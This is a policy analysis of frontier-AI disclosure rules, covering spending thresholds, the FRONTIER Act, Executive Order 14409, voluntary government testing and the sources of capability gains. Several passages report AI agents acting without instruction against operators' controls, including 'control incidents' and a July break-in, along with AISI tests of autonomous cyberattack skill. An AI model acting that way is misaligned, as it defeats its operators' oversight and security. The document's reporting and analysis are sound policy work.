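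The post also illustrates why spending can be a better test than revenue or users. Safe Superintelligence, an AI company, spends large sums on research and intends to release nothing until it has built a superintelligent system. Ball thinks the public has an obvious interest in how it handles the risks. A duty to disclose at release would yield nothing from this company for years, and a revenue threshold might never cover it. By contrast, Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, probably has enough users to have to publish a model spec but spends too little on research to have to publish a safety framework.

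This suggests that the major-decision duty is harder to put into statutory language than a spending threshold, but it doesn't show that Ball had abandoned the Carnegie proposal. The paper left the particular duties open, and drafters who need votes will naturally borrow from a bill that has already passed.

### Spending thresholds in Congress

State laws have not moved towards the Carnegie model. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and set a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both with California's language.

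In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue and would require developers to publish a report when they deployed a new frontier model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found that the draft copied some transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53.

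The narrower bill that the sponsors introduced on 23 July added a spending test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to a company once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The company becomes a large frontier developer if, over 36 months, it and its affiliates have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million. A higher tier begins at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

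This is a version of the mixture that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a sensible intermediate step, and it fixes some weak points in Ball's draft. The bill counts money a company has "paid or incurred" on AI development, however its accounts treat the cost, so a company couldn't postpone coverage by spreading the price of a cluster over several years. A company must also have trained a very large model, so the bill wouldn't cover a big firm that is only experimenting with AI.

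The revenue requirement creates a gap. A company like Safe Superintelligence could spend billions and train an enormous model, but if it sold nothing, it might not earn $50 million in three years. It would then have to provide incident reports, and a release report if it deployed a model, but not a safety framework or regular reports on internal use. Ball chose spending as his test partly to include that company.

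The bill also allows the Commerce Department to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not to lower them. This makes sense if the main worry is that the law will cover ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. But it doesn't help if dangerous capabilities become cheap, the case that most worried Ball and Ramakrishnan.

The FRONTIER Act imposes no general duty to disclose major decisions, and no other bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. The nearest equivalent is the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which covers a significant change in how a company deploys a frontier model if the change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The examples are publishing the model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it and adding a new feature. Because the definition depends at least partly on how a change affects risk, Larkfield's harness or relaxed safeguard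 could meet it.

A newer checkpoint doesn't fit the definition well, because Larkfield would be changing the model, not how it deploys the model. But elsewhere the bill refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which implies that retraining does count. The Commerce Department would have to resolve this when it sets criteria for substantial modifications, which the bill gives it 180 days to do. Developers would also describe their own process for recognising a substantial modification.

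Bullock considers federal rulemaking of this kind a large advantage over state law. He points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Federal rules could set a minimum standard. Rulemaking could also clarify "substantial capability gain" or "substantial marginal risk" if Congress adopted those phrases. The statute could state the general duty, and an agency could publish examples and revise them as methods changed. Bullock warns that courts have grown sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into a statute, so Congress would have to grant the authority clearly.

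Large developers would also send the Commerce Department quarterly summaries on internal use, much like California's, and pay for an annual independent audit. The summaries resemble the Carnegie paper's regular report, but they cover risks the company has assessed rather than every major capability it has discovered.

The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it passed in its current form, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this provision targets. A duty to disclose major decisions would then have to come from Congress or, as far as the statute allowed, from the Commerce Department's rules.

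## The case for voluntary and confidential disclosure

A developer can also voluntarily let the government test a new model, and officials can keep what they learn confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a larger voluntary system.

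The best reason to keep disclosure confidential is that some findings are dangerous to publish. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A detailed public notice would have helped attackers find the flaws before anyone had fixed them.

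In a more recent case, three federal cyber agencies confirmed on 2 December that American AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some of the cryptography that now protects digital communications. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies didn't name the affected systems, which gives the owners some time to replace them before attackers know which ones to study.

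Officials with security clearance can also judge some risks better than a developer can. A model's marginal risk depends on what people can already do without it, and the National Security Agency (NSA) knows more than any AI company about what foreign hackers can already do. The agency can use that knowledge in a private review but could not explain it in a public report.

A voluntary process can also start and change quickly. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that by May 2026 the government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with companies, including some of unreleased models. Congress had not passed a law requiring any of these evaluations.

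### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified way of measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
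2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with other senior officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access is meant to help them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

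The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share responsibility for the design. The NSA has the most power because its director decides which models qualify. In August its deputy director said he wanted access to "all the models" but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

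The order counts the 30-day window back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. Many news reports count from the public release instead. Suppose Larkfield plans to give its new flagship (decision 4) to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could have access from 1 September, 61 days before the public. Larkfield could also offer five days of access, or none, because the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance.

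Developers have less choice about the designation than about granting access. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that the NSA uses a benchmark the developer "can't see or contest" to label a model, and that the developer can refuse only the second step, handing over access (Breaking Defense, 2026). Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

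The 30-day limit was a compromise. A draft that Trump planned to sign on 21 May allowed 90 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), citing Semafor, says that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks each called Trump shortly before the signing ceremony. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day window would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. National security officials had wanted 90 days, while industry executives wanted about two weeks. OpenAI supported the original draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls the voluntary framework a "workable starting point", though it expects some to dislike the 30-day limit.

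Two weeks might be enough to run cyber tests, but it is much less likely to be enough for hospitals and banks to fix what the tests reveal. The dispute was therefore partly about whether the review should only measure a danger or also give people time to prepare for it.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but it would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials presented it to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so participants had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished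 on 10 September.

The public therefore knows about the definition of a covered model only from people who attended these meetings. In an earlier *Scoop* (2026), on 4 August, they told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source described the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean".

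The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap, because a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, an article for The Daily Signal, that officials told companies they might extend the framework to such models.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. The order allows a developer to approach the government about a model still under development, but companies that follow this advice will give the government much less early warning. A reviewer who sees only nearly finished models will learn little about training runs or the months of internal use, when several of the 2026 incidents happened.

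Secrecy also makes it harder for smaller companies to take part. Semafor reports industry concern that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer because they don't know enough about the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could also miss important models if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

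### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Within weeks of signing the order, the administration showed that it could restrict a model without its developer's consent. In June it banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, a move the Brennan Center called "chaotic." De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the government used an export-control order, which led to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models. Other accounts give eighteen days. American customers lost access too, possibly because a company that can't reliably check its users' nationality may have to exclude everyone to obey such a ban.

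Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to do this, so the episode doesn't contradict the order's promise of a voluntary process. But a developer deciding whether to cooperate has to consider everything the government can do, including under other laws. De Mooy suspects that companies go along because they think resisting would hurt them more. She also mentions a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and a list of roughly 100 organisations approved for access, for which the government has published no criteria.

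A supporter of the arrangement could welcome this pressure, because if officials can restrict a dangerous model anyway, a developer has a good reason to show it to them early and agree on safeguards. But the same power can discourage candour. If Larkfield reports that its new model is unusually good at hacking into banks, it may give officials grounds to suspend the model, whereas it may be able to release the model on schedule if it shares only what they ask for. It isn't clear whether anything Anthropic had told officials led to the suspension, but other developers will have noticed that it might have.

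Unlimited discretion also makes favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the administration could use the government's role in choosing early partners against companies it is in conflict with, Tom's Hardware reports. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. That dispute predates the order and does not show that officials misused model reviews, but it makes it harder for a company to assume that a secret decision about its model rests only on test results.

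### Public screening criteria and classified tests

A developer can't volunteer the right information if it doesn't know which decisions officials care about. De Mooy accepts that the government should keep some technical details of its tests classified, but argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether officials will want to review the model.

Her remedy is modeled on export controls, under which the government has long published simple thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials would publish a threshold based on compute or capability. A company would know to come forward when its model crossed that threshold, and classified tests would then determine how dangerous the model was.

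Suppose the screen were a success rate of 40 percent on a public cyber benchmark, measured without safeguards and with the best harness the developer plans to use. The table compares this invented screen with the framework as Axios's sources describe it.

| Larkfield's decision | Framework as reported | With the public screen |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an unreleased model work inside the company (3) | Probably no review, since Larkfield plans no release | Larkfield would know that the model qualifies, but the rule would need a start date other than release |
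| Swaps in a newer checkpoint (5) | Unclear whether this is a new model | Review if the score passes 40 percent |
| Connects a model to a new harness (7) | Unclear, since the weights stay the same | Review if the harness lifts the score past 40 percent |
| Relaxes a cyber safeguard for chosen customers (9) | Unclear | No new result, since the benchmark already ignores safeguards |

The screen makes two uncertain cases much clearer but does little for the relaxed safeguard. To cover that decision, officials would need a separate rule about who can use a model. De Mooy similarly calls compute a screen and "not a definition of risk". She would add checks for important changes after training, how a company releases a model and how widely people use it, and would let officials update the criteria.

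Publishing a screen has drawbacks. A company could hold a model just below 40 percent on the chosen benchmark, or stop running the benchmark. Foreign governments would also learn roughly what level of ability worries the United States, though they could guess much of this already. These drawbacks seem smaller than those of a voluntary system in which companies don't know when to disclose.

De Mooy also proposes limits on the review. When the review period ended, the developer could release the model unless officials identified a legal authority for further restriction and explained why they were using it. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. None of this would reveal how the classified tests work.

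### Trade secrets, leaks and compelled speech

Disclosure can be both confidential and mandatory. California, for example, already requires large developers to send confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments. The arguments for confidentiality therefore don't necessarily support making disclosure voluntary.

Developers can often protect trade secrets by dividing a report in two. Suppose Larkfield's large reinforcement-learning run (decision 2) uses a new way of generating training tasks. A public description could let rivals copy in a few weeks what took Larkfield two years to develop. But most readers only need to know that the run greatly improved the model's cyber abilities, and what Larkfield did about it. Larkfield could publish those facts and explain the method in a confidential annex for officials.

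Companies use a similar arrangement when they first sell shares to the public. Tech Times reports that Anthropic filed a confidential draft registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June. A company that files this way can answer the regulator's questions in private, but it has to publish a registration statement before it sells the shares.

A confidential annex would help protect Larkfield's secrets, but Larkfield would be tempted to put embarrassing facts there too, so officials would need the power to move material into the public report. Rivals would also learn from news of a large gain that some new method works. A short delay before publication could reduce the benefit to rivals.

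Leaks are a harder problem for confidential reporting, but a voluntary system doesn't avoid them. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary program could also attract attackers because it would concentrate model details and information about cyber threats in federal systems. The risk therefore depends on what information the government holds, whether or not companies had to provide it. Officials could reduce the risk by examining the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and keeping only their conclusions.

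Of the objections to compulsory disclosure, free speech most directly favours a voluntary system. SpaceXAI's pending challenge to California's training-data law rests partly on the claim that the state is compelling it to speak, and a company can't make that claim about a report it chose to write. A compulsory law could probably weaken the objection by requiring separate public and government reports, with the public one limited to facts such as dates, test scores and safeguards, and the company's opinions about catastrophic risk going only to officials. A court could still object to the public report, or to making a company write an assessment it disagrees with. A voluntary system avoids this legal risk by letting companies stay silent, but those that do may be the ones whose decisions most need scrutiny.

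### The September accord and the October guidance

The accord that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says the accord left room for future regulation but relied largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

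On 3 December the companies and the administration set a deadline of 31 December for each company to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep its models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the companies committed to having minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

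Outsiders can check companies against these dates. But the reported commitments mostly concern how companies supervise themselves, and none requires a company to tell officials about a training run, a release or a change to a model. An auditor could find a serious weakness and report it to the board without the public hearing about it.

In September, Axios reported that the secret framework contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly. New federal guidance deals with disclosure more directly. On 16 October, the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that companies should share information about control incidents and near-misses with the government and, where appropriate, tell the public as early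 as feasible. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that, at about the same time, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told AI labs to report incidents.

The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action that an AI agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that this excludes actions caused by an outsider's malicious instructions, and gives examples beyond cybersecurity, such as unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. The July break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify, but it is less clear whether California's law would cover it.

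The agencies could define incidents this broadly partly because a company faces no penalty under the guidance for misjudging one. This is an advantage of voluntary reporting, particularly for near-misses, which companies might hide if reporting them could lead to a fine. But with voluntary reporting, an official who receives no reports can't tell whether nothing happened or a company kept quiet.

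The government's ability to use the reports is also in doubt. The testing centre that would receive them, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The NSA has far greater resources, but its strength is in security rather than the full range of AI risks.

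The centre's silence also shows the drawback of a process that can change quickly. In June, Senator Budd asked the White House about reports that someone had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). A statute could have required the centre to keep publishing until Congress changed the law.

### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress has passed no law to replace this voluntary system. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill with a spending test, is still pending. Fortune (2026) reports that Trahan, one of its sponsors, wants a civilian-led framework. Such a framework would reduce the dependence on the NSA.

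The bill's original text would block new state duties, but on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. The full text of the revised version was not yet public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the change becomes law, a state could still add a duty to disclose major decisions. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

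De Mooy writes that another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. This requirement would ensure that some elected officials learned of incidents even if the public did not.

Some developers also want more than a voluntary system. When Trump signed the order in June, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder points out that such a rule could also favour large, well-funded companies and keep Chinese open models out of the American market.

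The new Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 31 more votes than Democrats hold in the House and 11 more than they hold in the Senate, if every member voted.

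## Which decisions have brought large capability gains or added risk

The disagreement over disclosure is partly about where capability gains come from. Large pretraining runs still do much to determine how good a model can become, but since 2024 some of the biggest measured gains have come from reinforcement learning on existing models, from later checkpoints, and from the computing power and software around a model. If nearly all important gains came with new, larger models instead, a rule based on releases or training compute would catch them, and a wider duty would mostly add paperwork.

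### New training runs

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first "reasoning model". OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning and had it use more computing power for each answer. OpenAI probably started from GPT-4o, its flagship at the time, so the capability gains did not come from a larger pretraining run.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much o1 gained from reasoning training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's models to their benchmark scores. It used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match o1, then divided that by GPT-4o's compute. This ratio, called the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI probably used less than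 20 percent more compute to train o1 than to train GPT-4o.

Suppose Larkfield has a base model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds a reinforcement-learning run of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is well below California's threshold of 10²⁶. But if the run improves scores as much as a ninefold increase in the base model's training compute would, the model will score like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

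The estimate is rough because outsiders have few data points and have to guess which model a developer started from. For a similar pair of Claude models, Epoch AI found gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The gains were also uneven. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing.

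OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, a later example, with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still got better results on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an illustration in which spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on newer post-training methods achieves the same performance as spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older post-training methods. These figures leave out experiments, where much of the money went. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The amount that a compute rule counts can therefore fall while the company spends more on research, which is a point in favour of a spending threshold.

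According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. A common estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so these models would have used less than 6 × 10²⁵. Most frontier models would have been below California's threshold if it had existed then. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute but did not clearly beat its rivals.

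Epoch AI expected this to change because developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Further gains would then require more total compute again. If that is right, a rule based on compute will cover more of the important models in future than it would have in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines overall progress by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four capability measures and checking which best predicted later results. On three measures, the best curve treated reasoning models separately from others. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

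Developers adopted reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and larger inference budgets within a few months of each other, so the study can't separate their effects. The three measures on which progress sped up also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Progress may have been slower in areas where answers are difficult to check this way.

Pretraining still matters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's performance after reinforcement learning is predictable from its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. It also suggests that diminishing returns in pretraining carry over to later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which compares models on public leaderboards, finds that base models with more compute sometimes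 score lower than smaller ones, but that the best scores post-trained models reach rise quite steadily with pretraining compute. Notice of a large pretraining run therefore gives officials some indication of how capable the finished model might be, but not of when post-training will bring out that capability.

A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as methods improve. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to match a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Earlier work, which focused on pretraining, had put the factor at about 3. On the newer estimate, a year after a model was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could match it with between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the estimate covers only the compute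 needed to match existing capabilities, it matters more for the spread of dangerous capabilities than for their first appearance.

### Newer checkpoints under the same name

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out long cyberattacks. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

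In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample, but the newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases".

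The simulated networks in the tests had no active defenders, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

The case is also weaker evidence about updates to products already in use than it first appears. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the weaker version was an early internal checkpoint and the stronger one was what Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. Those partners had the stronger model from the start, so Anthropic had not quietly improved a model they were already using. AISI's April results were for a weaker model than the one in use. A release report could mislead in the same way if a developer tests one checkpoint and releases another.

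Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. On this index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and the early Mythos checkpoint was very close to it. The April checkpoint was about seven months ahead, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's next named release, Mythos 5, improved only modestly, scoring 36.7 percent on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview. The gain between two checkpoints with the same name may therefore have been larger than the gain from Mythos 5.

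Most changes to a model probably matter far less than this. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reproduces results from AlphaCode, a model that writes computer programs. Its developers made six changes to a small version, one after another, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent. Two of the changes together added 5.6 percentage points and another added 1.1, while the other three each lowered the score by less than a point. AlphaCode is old, but the example is useful because it separates the effect of each change. A rule requiring a full report on each change would have produced three reports on changes that didn't help.

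Named releases can also leave a particular risk roughly unchanged. A commenter in *GPT-5.5 released*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as a version of GPT-5.4 on two of four self-improvement evaluations, better on one and worse on one. GPT-5.5's results on other benchmarks were impressive. The comparison is informal, but it shows why an overall judgment of whether a model is better can hide what officials most want to know.

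### More computing power for each answer

The gains of reasoning models are hard to credit to one decision because developers usually train a model to reason and give it more inference compute at the same time. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. He plotted the newer model's scores against the length of its answers and estimated how it would score if it wrote only as much as the older one. He attributed any advantage that remained at that length to the training, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

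| Benchmark | Gain from training, at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that each source contributed about half. But even with its extended reasoning switched off, the newer Claude model wrote about twice as much as the older one. Ord's method accounts for this, so his split is probably more accurate for this pair. The comparison still covers only one pair of models, and the assumption about the base model may be wrong.

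The training made the large inference gain in the table possible by teaching the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Giving the older model more time might not have helped nearly as much. However, users saw the gain only when someone paid for the longer reasoning.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. If this relationship holds at smaller scales, Larkfield's tenfold increase in a model's inference budget (decision 8) would improve the model about as much as a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Neither a release rule nor a training-compute rule would cover the increase in inference budget.

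AISI's cyber tests provide more direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. To compare models over time, AISI normally limits them to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per task. With that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. Without it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. On the simulated networks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many, and expected recent models to do even better with more.

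Developers sometimes sell extra inference as a separate product. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* notes that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI gave the version that uses more inference a new name, but it could have increased inference without changing the name.

High cost limits how many people can use these gains, but perhaps not for long. In reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls fast. An expensive test today can therefore give some warning of which capabilities many more people will be able to afford later. This makes a developer's test budget almost as important to disclose as the score.

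### New harnesses and tools

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September 2026, shows how much a harness can change a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games in which players have to work out the rules and goals. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness.

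| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, but with the setting held at high, changing the harness added 45.1 points. With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 percent run.

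ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, considers only the Standard results directly comparable, because that test gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with features its developer designed. Those features differ between companies, so a higher score could come from better software rather than a better model.

Some early coverage missed this distinction. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the site's own launch story and others compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness, a gain of 54.9 points. The Provider Adapter added another 37.2 points to Astra's score. On this benchmark, the new model seems to have contributed more than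 the harness did, although the split might have been different if ARC Prize had also run Sol with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol, without retraining the model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its history. ARC Prize's usual harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long.

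However, OpenAI says it already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. If so, its customers gained nothing when the score tripled. The change corrected a test that had understated what the product could do. It therefore only indirectly supports a duty to disclose new harnesses. It more strongly supports requiring developers to report test results with the harness they use, alongside results with a standard one.

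Outsiders can build harnesses too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its open-source harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but if it is roughly right, anyone with access to the model could get a similar gain on these games. A disclosure duty that applied only to Anthropic would not reveal gains made by outsiders.

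Improving a model without retraining it from scratch is not new. Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, asking it to reason step by step, and generating many answers before choosing one. They used published results to estimate how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on the relevant benchmark. For most of the techniques it was more than five times as much, and for some it was more than twenty times. Any extra training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original run.

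An agent harness let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a coding benchmark. GPT-4 had probably used ten times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that the harness improved performance by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would. The harness also used about 80 times as much inference compute. In another case, a small model generated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model checked them and chose the best. This combination beat a model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train.

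The review relied on other researchers' results and reports little confidence in any single estimate. Papers about new techniques tend to cover those that worked, so the average harness or tool that a company tries probably brings a smaller gain than the published ones.

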